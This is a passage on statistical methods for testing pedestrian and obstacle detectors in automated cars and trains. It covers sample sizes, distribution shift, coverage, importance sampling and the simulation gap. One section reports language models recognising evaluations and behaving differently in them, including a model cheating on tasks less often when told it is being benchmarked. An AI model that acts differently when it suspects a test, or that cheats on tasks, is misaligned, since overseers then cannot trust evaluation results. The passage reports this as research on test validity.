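For example, the correlation would be about 0.1 if the detector made errors only on drives into a low sun, and got one image in ten wrong on those drives. Such a drive would almost certainly include an error in its 1,000 images. Therefore, 1,000 drives without an error show with 95% confidence that at most three drives in 1,000 are into a low sun. Since one image in ten is wrong on those drives, at most about three images in 10,000 are wrong overall, which is again one in 3,300.

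Taking more images from the same drives hardly helps. Reducing the number of images per drive from 1,000 to ten still leaves an effective sample size of about 5,300, and no number of images per drive can raise it above 10,000. To reach an effective sample size of a million, the testers would need about 100,900 drives.

The effective sample size is exact for the precision of an average, but only a guide to the bound from a test without failures, because errors with the same correlation can cluster in different ways that give different bounds. The testers also cannot measure the correlation of errors if the test found none. They could estimate it from an earlier version of the detector that made errors, if they have reason to think the new version's errors cluster in the same way. Otherwise they can count larger units.

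### Images, encounters, drives or sites

Suppose each of the 1,000 drives includes five pedestrians at kerbs and stays within one of 20 districts. The same test can then count as a million trials or as 20.

| Unit | Trials | Bound from a test without failures, at 95% confidence | What could make the trials dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1,000,000 | 1 in 334,000 images | Glare that lasts for many images |
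| Encounter | 5,000 | 1 in 1,670 encounters | Weather or a dirty camera that affects a whole drive |
| Drive | 1,000 | 1 in 334 drives | A local feature, such as a mural of people that confuses the detector |
| District | 20 | 1 in 7 districts | Anything that affects the whole town, such as the season |

A drive fails if the detector misses at least one of its five pedestrians, so a bound on failed drives differs from a bound on missed pedestrians. Suppose at most one drive in 334 fails. If the detector misses all five pedestrians on each failed drive, it could miss up to one pedestrian in 334. If it never misses more than one per drive, the bound is one in 1,670. A tester who is sure that drives are independent, but not that encounters are, can claim only the bound of one pedestrian in 334.

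The best unit for counting trials is the smallest one that testers can defend as independent. Zhao and colleagues accept a trip, a mission or a scenario, if the assumptions hold at that level. Salako and Muhammad count each decision by a safety monitor as a trial, not each reading from a camera or lidar. They include only decisions made in one set of conditions, such as dry urban driving by day within a narrow range of speeds. They acknowledge that successive decisions may still be linked, and that driving data can cluster by route and weather.

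They also calculated what happens when an assessor doubts that the trials are independent. In their example, the requirement is at most one failure in 100 decisions, and the developers aimed for one in 10,000. As decisions without a failure accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence that the system meets the requirement first rises, then falls towards zero.

A simpler comparison shows how a record without failures can be evidence that a system is unreliable. Suppose a good detector fails independently in one trial in 10,000, while a bad one fails in one trial in 100 overall, but in unbroken runs that average 10,000 failures. The good detector has practically no chance of completing a million trials without a failure. The bad one has a 36% chance, because the intervals between its runs of failures last 990,000 trials on average. If these are the only two possibilities, a detector that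 completes a million trials without a failure is almost certainly the bad one.

The fall in confidence depends on worst-case assumptions. A detector that never fails would also produce a clean record, but the worst-case calculation assumes that a good detector only just meets its developers' target. Salako and Zhao found that a test with some failures can sometimes give more confidence than one with none. Isolated failures are some evidence against long runs. The researchers advise assessors to establish how much confidence they have in a system before they test it, because if they start with too little, even favourable results will eventually reduce it. Testers can also reduce the doubt itself by spreading their encounters over many days, routes and kinds of weather instead of driving for longer in the same conditions.

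### Changes in the surroundings

A test can stop being representative even if the software stays the same. Suppose a car's detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 but one electric scooter rider in 100, and its makers tested it in a town without scooters. A scooter rental company then opens there, and riders become 2% of the people the car meets. The failure rate rises to 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0003, or about one in 3,400, roughly three times the original rate.

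In 500 encounters, the company's cars would meet about ten scooter riders, but the company would have only a 14% chance of seeing even one failure. Monitoring what the cars meet is therefore a much faster way to discover that an old result no longer applies. However, if the detector labels scooter riders as pedestrians, its records will not show the change.

Trains face the same problem, even though they run on fixed tracks. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes how the German project safe.trAIn built a safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. Zeller and Schnitzer note that the train's surroundings are hard to specify in advance and likely to change during its working life. They want an onboard monitor that reliably detects situations unlike those in the training data. The project could not demonstrate that it had dealt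 adequately with rare and unusual cases, and demonstrating this would require such a monitor.

Moving to a new city changes many conditions at once. In the IIHS figures, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Relative to local human drivers, its cars therefore crashed about 2.7 times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix. This gap may not all be due to a drop in performance, because the software may have changed between the periods when Waymo drove most of its miles in each city, and the human drivers differ too. But anyone who had applied the Phoenix result to San Francisco would have expected far too few crashes.

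There is less evidence for Waymo's newer cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on pricing insurance for automated cars as they enter new areas, counts 648 Waymo crashes in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between June 2025 and April 2026. It leaves out nine other cities, including Atlanta and Miami, because only those four had both stable coverage throughout the period and reliable mileage figures.

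Pedestrians may also adapt to the cars. If they learn that robotaxis always stop, more of them may step out in front of one. Suppose the share who do so rises from one in 100 to one in 20, and the detector still misses one pedestrian in 10,000, whether or not they step out. The number of people who step out unnoticed then rises from one to five per million encounters. No test before release can measure this adaptation, because it happens only once the cars are common.

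Supervised test drives may be a misleading starting point. Wachenfeld points out that having a person in the driver's seat does not represent real use and could change how other road users behave. A pedestrian may wait for the person behind the wheel to nod, but a driverless car has no one to do so.

### New versions of the software

Testing in every season takes a year, but few developers leave their software unchanged for that long, and they may replace it several times before the tests are finished. The hardware also changes, since a new car model may carry its cameras at a different height. Wachenfeld gives the life of a car model as five to seven years, compared with about 20 for aircraft and locomotives.

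*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires some road testing for every version. It says that relying on data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for learned components, because nobody can explain the models well enough. Salako and Muhammad likewise limit their results to the period between significant updates, which include further training and changes to the threshold at which a classifier reports something.

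Repeating the whole test for each version is sometimes feasible. If 100 cars each drive ten hours a day and meet 20 pedestrians an hour, they will have 30,000 encounters in a day and a half. That would be enough for a bound of one in 10,000 if the encounters were independent, but they would all come from the same two days of weather. Repeating a test of death rates is not feasible, because each version would need 275 million miles.

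Developers can fill in the missing seasons by running the new version on recordings from the old test, which already have labels. The cameras must be the same, and the developers must not have used those recordings to train or repair the new version. If they have, the new version may get a perfect score only because they corrected those particular errors.

Another method is shadow mode, which Zeller and Schnitzer recommend for testing in normal operation. The new version processes the sensor data in vehicles that are already in service, but the old version stays in control. Engineers can then compare the two. Every failure of the new version is either one that the old version shares or one that it avoids, so

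p_new ≤ p_old + d

where d is the probability that the new version fails in an encounter that the old one handles correctly.

Suppose the company is 95% confident that the old version fails in at most one in 10,000 encounters. It runs the new version in shadow mode for a million independent encounters, examines every disagreement and finds no case in which only the new version failed. It can then be 99% confident that d, the probability that only the new version fails in an encounter, is at most 4.6 in a million. Adding the two bounds gives at least 94% confidence that the new version fails in at most one in about 9,560 encounters.

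This method does not require anyone to explain either network, so it partly answers the objection to using old data. It needs more encounters than a fresh test but far less labelling, because the engineers examine only the disagreements. They also do not need to find the pedestrians whom both versions miss, because the old bound already includes those failures. However, that bound is valid only if the surroundings have not changed since the old test. If the new version would have driven differently, for instance by approaching a crossing faster, the old version's encounters no longer represent those the new version would have.

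An assessor may instead have reasons to think that the new version is no worse than the old one, such as a small and well-understood repair. Salako and Zhao cite work that includes this belief in a conservative Bayesian calculation, both for a replaced system and for an old system in a new environment. In the simplest version, the assessor adds her doubts about the old version and the update. If she is 95% sure that the old version met the bound and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, she can be only 85% sure that the new one meets it. To stay at 95%, she could start with 99% confidence in the old version, but she would then need to be 96% sure about the update. Assessors can rarely be that sure about a retrained network, because retraining can change its response to any image.

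### Systems that can recognise a test

Test results also mislead if a system behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed the software in some of its diesel cars to detect the conditions of an official emissions test and reduce emissions fully only then.

Some language models can recognise tests although nobody programmed them to. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). This casts doubt on the premise that tests come from the operational profile, because signs of a test may be present in nearly every trial but rare in actual use.

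Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour, and any change may be for the worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was false.

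By contrast, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative post on the forum LessWrong, found that adding one line to the prompt could make a model look more honest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

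Even though a pedestrian detector does not reason about whether it is in a test, it can respond to features that occur only in tests, such as the backpacks that pedestrians on a test track wear to carry satellite receivers. Reweighting cannot correct for this if every test includes such a feature. Testers need some results from ordinary use for comparison, which is why OpenAI has begun to track the difference between its models' behaviour in tests and in use.

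## Testing when the causes of failure are not all known

A tester who samples at random from actual use does not need to know why a system fails, but she needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000.

To use fewer tests, the tester has to pick encounters in which failures are more likely, or let a few encounters stand for many others. Either way she needs a failure-cause model that gives her reason to think she knows where failures happen, even if it is only a list of conditions that worry the engineers. The reliability of these methods depends on how good that model is.

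### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448 (2022) is the car industry's standard for hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, for instance because a camera works poorly in glare. It sorts scenarios by whether the system behaves hazardously in them and whether the engineers know about them.

| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A pedestrian uses a marked crossing in daylight | Someone crosses in a costume that nobody thought to test, and the car stops |
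| Hazardous | The detector often misses people against a low sun | The software keeps changing its label for a person pushing a bicycle |

Uber's engineers presumably did not know about the last of these before the crash in Tempe.

A maker that follows the standard tries to make both known and unknown hazardous scenarios rare enough. It can deal with the known ones by improving the software or excluding some conditions from the operational design domain, then testing each scenario again. It has to search for the unknown ones, for example by driving on public roads, and then argue that those it has not found are rare. Finding one does not make the car safer until somebody fixes the problem.

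In the brake-valve inequality, r is the failure rate from unknown hazardous scenarios. A maker cannot work out r from the number of known scenarios or from how well the car now handles them.

### What full coverage leaves open

Scenario-based testing usually starts from logical scenarios, which give a range for each quantity. For example, a pedestrian might step out from between parked cars, 10 to 40 metres ahead, at 3 to 8 km/h. A concrete scenario fixes every value so that testers can run it. Testers divide the ranges into steps and aim for full combinatorial coverage, with at least one concrete scenario for each combination of steps.

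Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, proposed such a measure for autonomous robots. In their example, software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Tests in all three conditions would cover every distinction the software makes, but would not reveal that it was not designed to handle snow. Alexander and colleagues therefore want testers to list what the surroundings may contain, independently of the software, which would help in this example if the testers thought to include snow.

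Any coverage measure also relies on what Alexander and colleagues call a uniformity hypothesis. When testers put two situations in the same cell of a grid, they assume that the robot will behave the same in both, or at least fail in the same way. One test per cell is enough if so, but otherwise testers learn very little from one, since a detector that fails 95% of the time in a cell still has a 5% chance of passing.

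*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists what can go wrong with a car's camera through use: a shifted mounting, an impact, contaminants, obstructions, scratches and unusual vehicle settings. It arranges these in a grid and removes combinations that cannot occur, which leaves 108. Full coverage requires only one test of each, and a detector that missed one pedestrian in 100 in every combination would have a 34% chance of passing all 108 tests. Most cars presumably drive most of the time with none of these problems, but that condition is just one of the 108 and needs no more tests than the others.

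Four further grids cover manufacturing differences (72 combinations), ageing (36), the environment (12) and interactions with the rest of the car (24). With the earlier 108, that makes 252 combinations, which testers could run separately. But if the problems can occur together, there are up to 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 combinations, or about 81 million. Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying list also leaves out corner cases, such as reflections that produce ghost objects.

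Full coverage does not give a failure rate, because it doesn't measure how often each cell occurs in use or how often the system fails within it. It is also a poor rule for when to stop testing. Zhao and colleagues point out that the choice of steps for a continuous quantity is arbitrary, so testers can reach 100% coverage sooner by choosing wider steps.

Alexander and colleagues accept that coverage alone is not sufficient. They want a theory that justifies the cells, based for example on what has caused problems for similar robots. They also suggest planting faults in a robot to see whether the tests find them.

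### Whether chosen scenarios find faults faster

Zhao and colleagues want testers to estimate the probability of failure per scenario, θ. This is the probability that the car fails in a concrete scenario drawn at random from actual use:

θ = Σₓ I(x) × Op(x)

This is Pai's formula applied to the whole car, where Op(x) is the probability that scenario x occurs in use, and I(x) is 1 if the car fails in that scenario and 0 if it does not. Mile-based testing, in which the car simply drives on the road, estimates θ directly because the car meets scenarios in the same proportions as in use. Scenario-based testing can estimate θ only if testers know those proportions, both between logical scenarios and within each one.

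Many engineers expect scenario-based testing to be better at finding faults, which developers can then repair. Zhao and colleagues examine this with a model from research on software testing. In its simplest version, the car has one fault, which makes it fail in a share q of the scenarios in actual use. If a test triggers the fault, the developers remove it completely and do not introduce another. The fault therefore survives mile-based testing only if all t scenarios miss it, and the expected failure probability afterwards is

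q (1 − q)ᵗ

For scenario-based testing, suppose that there are n logical scenarios. The testers run tᵢ tests in the i-th one, and each has a probability dᵢ of triggering the fault. The expected failure probability afterwards is

q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

Which method is better depends on where the fault appears. If it is equally likely to appear in every logical scenario, all the dᵢ have the same value d, and scenario-based testing is better only if d is greater than q, meaning that the testers' scenarios trigger the fault more often than everyday driving does.

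The fault may instead lie within a single logical scenario. Suppose the testers divide their tests equally among the n scenarios, and a test in this scenario is as likely to trigger the fault as an encounter with the same scenario on the road. Scenario-based testing is then better if the scenario makes up much less than 1/n of actual use, and worse if it makes up much more.

Zhao and colleagues give only the algebra, so the numbers in this example are invented. There are 100 logical scenarios and 100,000 tests, and the fault causes ten failures per million scenarios before testing.

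| Share of actual use taken up by the scenario with the fault | Chance that a test in that scenario triggers the fault | Expected failures per million after mile-based testing | After scenario-based testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 3.7 | 0.0004 |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 20,000 | 3.7 | 9.5 |

In the first row, the fault is in a rare situation, which gets 1,000 tests instead of the 100 or so it would get on the road. In the second row, the fault is in everyday traffic, which gets 1,000 tests instead of about 20,000. The maker cannot tell which row applies without knowing something about where the fault is.

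The number of faults found can also be misleading. Edward Adams studied large IBM software systems and found many "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao and colleagues say these were over 60% of the faults, while Littlewood and Strigini had earlier reported about a third for what seem to be the same data. Removing 100 such bugs prevents one failure in 50 years of operation, a tenth as many as removing a single bug that causes a failure every five years. A scenario-based test that finds 100 faults may therefore improve safety less than a test drive that finds one.

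For a large fleet, rare faults still matter. If 5,000 cars drive around the clock, each 5,000-year bug causes about one failure a year.

### Choosing images by risk

Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, tried choosing tests by risk, using images of pedestrians. He asked a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, for conditions in which a camera might miss a pedestrian, then reviewed the suggestions and kept six that simple software could recognise. Each condition defines a "risk slice", a weighted subset of the images. The weight is higher if a miss would have severe consequences, the condition is common, it makes detection hard, or good average results might lead people to rely on the detector too much.

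| Risk slice | Weight | Share of the 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian possibly hidden by a vehicle | 0.23 | 12.2% |
| Night or low light | 0.19 | 0.2% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 24.9% |
| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% |
| Dense crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 10.0% |

An image's risk score is the sum of the weights of its slices. Hüger took 1,000 street images from a public dataset and compared the 200 with the highest scores to 200 random ones. "Critical failure discovery" was 98.5% for the high-scoring images, against 34.0% for the random ones and 35.0% for a simple set of hand-written rules.

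Most of this improvement follows from the definition of a critical failure. An image counts as one only if the detector misses someone in it and it belongs to at least one risk slice. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no slice, so a typical random selection could not score above about 37%. Random selection scored 34.0%, which means that the detector missed someone in about 93% of the randomly selected images that belonged to a slice. Choosing by risk raised that share only to 98.5%.

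The detector was also very weak. It missed 95.5% of the labelled pedestrians in the random images but only 87.3% in the supposedly riskier ones. One likely reason for the lower miss rate in the riskier images is that the tags for hidden, small and crowded pedestrians came from a detector's output. An image in which it found nobody could not get any of these tags, even if it contained several people. Hüger acknowledges that the tags may share blind spots with the detector under test.

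A high weight also can't make up for missing data. Only two of the 1,000 images were night scenes, and the method selected both. None of the three images with glare were among the 200 selected, because an image with only glare scored lower than one with a small pedestrian, and 249 images had small pedestrians. Hüger's rule for such cases is to report the result but state which slices have too little evidence, which is sensible for the conditions on the list.

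### Importance sampling

Testers who choose difficult scenarios can still estimate the failure rate in actual use if they correct for their choice. In importance sampling, they draw scenarios from a distribution g that favours likely failures, and divide the count for each failure by how many times more often they ran that scenario than it occurs on the road:

θ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ I(xᵢ) × Op(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

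If they run a scenario 1,000 times as often as it occurs, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose that a low sun affects one encounter in 1,000, and that the detector misses one pedestrian in 100 in those conditions. This known cause contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ to the failure rate. The testers run 10,000 encounters, all with a low sun, and see 100 failures. Their estimate is

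100 × 0.001 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁵

with a 95% interval from about 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. They would need about ten million ordinary encounters to estimate it as precisely, so they have reduced the number of tests by a factor of 1,000.

Now suppose that the detector also misses everyone who stands in front of an illuminated advertising screen at night. Nobody has thought of this condition, which occurs in one encounter in 10,000. The true failure rate is

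10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁴ × 1 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

or 11 times the estimate. None of the tests could reveal this, because the sun is never low at night. The interval gives no warning either, since it reflects only the variation among the tests that the testers ran. If they run a million more encounters with a low sun, the interval will close in on the wrong number.

The method gives the right answer on average only if g includes every scenario in which the system can fail. Testers can ensure this without knowing the causes by drawing some of their tests from ordinary use. But a small number of ordinary tests does not help much, because the estimate is correct only as an average over many test campaigns, and a maker runs only one. If 100 of the 10,000 tests are ordinary encounters, the chance that any of them involves an advertising screen is only about 1%. In 99 campaigns out of 100, the testers still report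 about 10⁻⁵. In the remaining one, they see a single failure with a weight of 100 and report about 10⁻², which is about 90 times too high.

To show that causes outside the list contribute less than one failure in 10,000 encounters, the testers need about 30,000 ordinary encounters without such a failure, the same number they would need without a list. In that many encounters, this detector would have a 96% chance of failing at least once. Importance sampling can therefore measure a known term in the inequality with few tests, but it does not reduce the number needed to bound r.

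### Separate results for each situation

Testers can also keep the ordinary mix of encounters and report the results separately for each situation. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) does this by keeping a running estimate of the detection rate for each combination of conditions. If the detector has found r of N people in a situation, the estimated rate is (r + 1)/(N + 2). An uncertainty score, u = 2/(N + 2), starts at 1 and falls as N grows. If the detector fails when the system is only 80% sure that it is raining, the system adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

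The researchers first simulated a detector with known failure rates in eight situations, and the estimates settled close to those rates after 5,000 trials. They then applied the method to a real detector, YOLOv12, on the 10,000 validation images of a public driving dataset. These are some of its results for detecting people.

| Situation | People in the images | Found | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty u |
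|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure would still be 65.3% if the detector had missed all 22 people in the fog. Reporting results by situation reveals such a weakness. With only 22 cases, the 95% interval for the detection rate in fog runs from 8% to 45%, still clearly below the overall rate. But the interval assumes the cases are independent, and the 22 people may come from a handful of images.

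Herd and colleagues also combine the situations into one overall figure, weighted by how often each occurs. The detection rate for people stays at 65.3%, but u is about 21 times as high as when they pool all the data. For bicycles, cars and trucks, it is 15 to 25 times as high. They conclude that pooling hides uncertainty. Part of the increase may come from dividing the data, because u depends only on the number of observations. If testers split the same data into 20 situations, the weighted average of u rises about twentyfold even if the detector performs equally well in all of them.

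The estimates for rare situations are also sensitive to errors in recording the conditions. Suppose the weather software wrongly records 1% of the people seen on clear days as seen in fog at dawn or dusk. That would add about 42 people to the 22 and double the estimated detection rate in fog to about 51%. Herd and colleagues found the same pattern when they deliberately moved clear-day results into other situations. The errors had a moderate effect on the estimate for snowy nights, for which they had plenty of data, but even small errors visibly changed the estimate for fog at dawn.

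Defining situations in more detail would describe the causes of failure better, but would leave less data for each situation. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 situations and 20 give about a million, most of which would have no data. With too few conditions, a situation such as "clear night" may mix people in light coats, whom the detector finds, with people in dark coats, whom it misses. Herd and colleagues mention this problem and acknowledge that the overall figure does not account for situations that nobody has met or thought of.

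### How often something new turns up

Statisticians can estimate how often such situations will occur without knowing what they are. The best-known method comes from I. J. Good, who published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If f₁ types have appeared exactly once in n independent observations, the probability that the next observation is of a new type is about

f₁ / n

Suppose testers sort 10,000 encounters from actual use into types, and 20 types appear only once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is then about 20/10,000, or 0.2%.

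To see why, we can remove each encounter from the sample in turn and check whether its type appears among the other 9,999. It does for all but the 20 encounters whose type appeared only once. So 20 of the 10,000 encounters would each have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

If the detector failed on every new type, these failures would add one failure per 500 encounters, 20 times a target of one in 10,000. In practice it will handle many new types correctly, but if it fails in even a tenth of encounters with new types, that adds one failure per 5,000 encounters, still twice the target.

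The result depends on how the testers define a type. If they describe each encounter in enough detail, every one is unique and the estimate is 100%. If they only distinguish day from night, nothing new turns up and the estimate is zero. The person in front of the advertising screen may count as "adult, night, dry", a type the testers have seen thousands of times. The estimate then leaves her out, even though the detector always misses her. It measures how often the testers will meet a new type, which may have little to do with what is difficult for the network.

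Clustered encounters also distort the estimate. If a test car passes a carnival and meets 30 people in costume, that type appears 30 times and does not count towards f₁, although the testers came across it on only one occasion. They can avoid this by counting the drives in which each type appears instead of the individual encounters.

Testers who have a random sample from actual use do not need this method to bound the failure rate. If the detector gets through all 10,000 encounters without a failure, the zero-failure formula supports a bound of about one in 3,300, whatever types the encounters belong to. The estimate of new types instead helps testers judge how complete a list of scenarios is before they rely on it.

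### Classes taken from the network itself

Testers might derive the types from the network instead of defining them themselves. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for cameras used to detect obstacles ahead of driverless freight trains.

They first calculate how many images a plain random test would need. If the network misses an obstacle in about 4% of images, estimating this rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 99.9% confidence takes 367,702 images. They consider 4% acceptable because the train would combine several detectors. But they doubt that testers can justify treating the images as independent. A network may group images in ways that people would not, so two obstacles that look different to a tester may exercise the same parts of the network.

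This is a good objection to testing with images that testers pick by hand for variety. It is weaker when the images are drawn independently and at random from actual use, because the trials are then independent no matter how the network groups the images.

The proposed alternative divides all possible images into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can be changed into the other in tiny steps without ever changing the network's output. A lorry and a cow on the track may both count as obstacles but belong to different classes, if every path from one to the other passes through images in which the network detects no obstacle. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) formalise this by approximating the network with a smooth function and measuring the length of a path between two images by how much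 the output changes along it. Images in the same class are connected by a path of length zero.

The number of test images comes from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get every type of coupon at least once. For the six faces of a die, the average is 14.7 rolls. If there are ℓ types with probabilities p₁ to p_ℓ, it is

E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × … × (1 − e^(−p_ℓx))] dx

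Peleska and colleagues work through an example with invented numbers. There are ten kinds of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. For each combination, they assume three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, which makes 330 classes in all. Two more groups cover correct results. If the network misses an obstacle in 2% of images, each of the 165 classes of misses has a probability of about 0.00012. They assume the same for false alarms.

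On average, it takes 52,617 random images to see every class at least once. Some runs need more, so each batch has 90,000 images, which was enough to cover every class in every simulation. Five batches, or 450,000 images, give an upper limit of just under 2.1% for the rate of missed obstacles, at 99.9% confidence.

A plain random test with the same 450,000 images and the same share of misses would give a limit of about 2.06%, so the classes do not make this limit any tighter. They do provide an estimate of how common an undiscovered class could be. In simulations by Peleska and colleagues, a class with a probability of one in 10,000 appeared in every batch. The class was first missing from a batch when they lowered its probability to one in 100,000, which they take as the limit for a class that the test has overlooked.

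The zero-failure formula gives a similar answer without a simulation. If testers fix the list of classes in advance and none of 450,000 independent images falls outside it, they can be 95% confident that the missing classes have a combined probability of at most one in 150,000. Testers still need about 3/p images to rule out an overlooked class with probability p, as many as they need to rule out a failure rate of p, although Gleirscher and colleagues present the coupon-collector test as a way to avoid the very large samples that a plain test needs for low error rates.

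The method also assumes that engineers can calculate the classes for a network of realistic size, and the example does not use a trained network. Even with a complete list of classes, testers would still need a correct label for every image. The network gives the same output for an empty track as for a track with a boulder it has overlooked, and a path of constant output may connect the two images, which would put them in the same class. Testers who had seen only the empty track might then consider the whole class safe.

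Finally, the test needs a large collection of images to draw from at random. When Peleska and colleagues wrote their paper, no public dataset of real obstacles on railway tracks existed, and they expected to rely heavily on artificially altered images even after one became available. The limit of one in 150,000 would then apply to the mix of images produced by the image-altering software, which may differ from what a train encounters on the line.

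## What simulated tests can show

A simulator can produce encounters much faster than driving on real roads can. If 1,000 computers each simulate one encounter per second, they complete a billion in less than twelve days. By the zero-failure formula, a billion encounters without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 330 million. But this bound applies to simulated encounters, and a maker needs a bound for real encounters.

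### The parts of a virtual test

A fully virtual test simulates the traffic and the road, people's behaviour, the signals that reach the sensors, and the vehicle's response to steering and braking. Testers can also keep some of these real. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives on an empty track while its software receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, testers insert virtual objects into the data from the car's real sensors. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies and found so many mixtures of real and simulated parts that they classify six components of each test separately.

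A simulator can mislead engineers in two ways. If it is more benign than reality, it hides failures and gives them false confidence. If it produces failures that do not happen in reality, they waste time on false alarms.

The vehicle is the easiest part to model. Its motion follows known mechanics, so engineers can work out how much a 5% error in tyre friction changes the stopping distance. But they cannot predict how a slightly wrong reflection in a simulated image changes what a neural network detects, so they don't know which inaccuracies in the image matter.

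Simulated data can differ greatly from real data. A 2026 competition asked entrants to train detectors for roadside lidar on data from digital twins, simulated copies of real sites. *Solution for UCF UrbanTwin V2X-Real Track* (2026) reports that the typical pedestrian was 1.84 metres wide in the simulated data and 0.74 metres wide in the real data. Even if perfectly aligned, bounding boxes for the two would overlap by only about 35%, and the scoring rules required 50%. Another entry, *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026), reports that the twins contained no walking pedestrians. The entrants found these differences because they had real data to compare with.

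Human behaviour is hard to simulate for another reason. A simulated pedestrian follows a programmed rule, such as crossing when the next car is more than four seconds away. Intent-recognition software could predict her perfectly by learning that rule, but this would not show that it can predict a real person who hesitates or waits to see whether the car slows down. To write a realistic model, the programmers would need to know how people behave around automated cars, which is part of what the test is supposed to find out.

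### The limit set by disagreement

Suppose testers could run every encounter twice, once on the road and once in the simulator. Each real failure would either also occur in the simulation or occur only on the road. Therefore

p_real ≤ p_sim + δ

where p_real and p_sim are the real and simulated failure rates, and δ is the share of encounters in which the two verdicts differ. This is the same reasoning as for a new software version in shadow mode. False alarms do not undermine the bound, so δ can leave them out and count only the failures that the simulator misses.

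If the maker knows only that δ is below one in 1,000, a billion clean simulated runs give

p_real ≤ 0.001 + 0.000000003

More simulated runs reduce only the second number, so the maker cannot support a bound of one in a million, however many simulations it runs.

To support a bound of one in a million, the maker has to show that δ, the rate at which simulated and real runs disagree, is itself below one in a million. That takes about three million matched runs without a disagreement, and each matched run includes a real encounter. If the simulated runs also have no failures, the maker has about three million real encounters without a failure. These support the bound on their own, so the simulator hasn't reduced the amount of real testing needed.

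Published realism scores are far from what such a bound needs. The self-driving truck developer Waabi reports a score of 99.7% for its simulator, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Waabi recreates real scenarios in the simulator and compares the vehicle's simulated and real trajectories (Tech Brew, 2025). The score therefore does not measure whether the verdicts match. Nearly identical trajectories can lead to different verdicts, as when a car passes ten centimetres from a pedestrian in the simulator but hits her on the road. Even if the remaining 0.3% were the share of encounters with different verdicts, the bound could not be lower than one failure in 333 encounters.

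### A model car in two rooms

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran matched tests with a small model car that had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles. They tried a modular driving system, which found obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path, and an end-to-end system, which turned camera images directly into driving commands. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or a lane departure.

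| Software and setting | Real | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real sensor data with virtual objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, difficult layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, difficult layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the same layout, the simulator made one system look more reliable than it was and the other less reliable. On an easier layout, neither system failed in any kind of test, so comparing results there would have suggested that the simulator was accurate.

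The researchers then gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles instead of its own detections, and it passed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. Its failures on the difficult layout had therefore come from perception. They had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data was cleaner than the real data.

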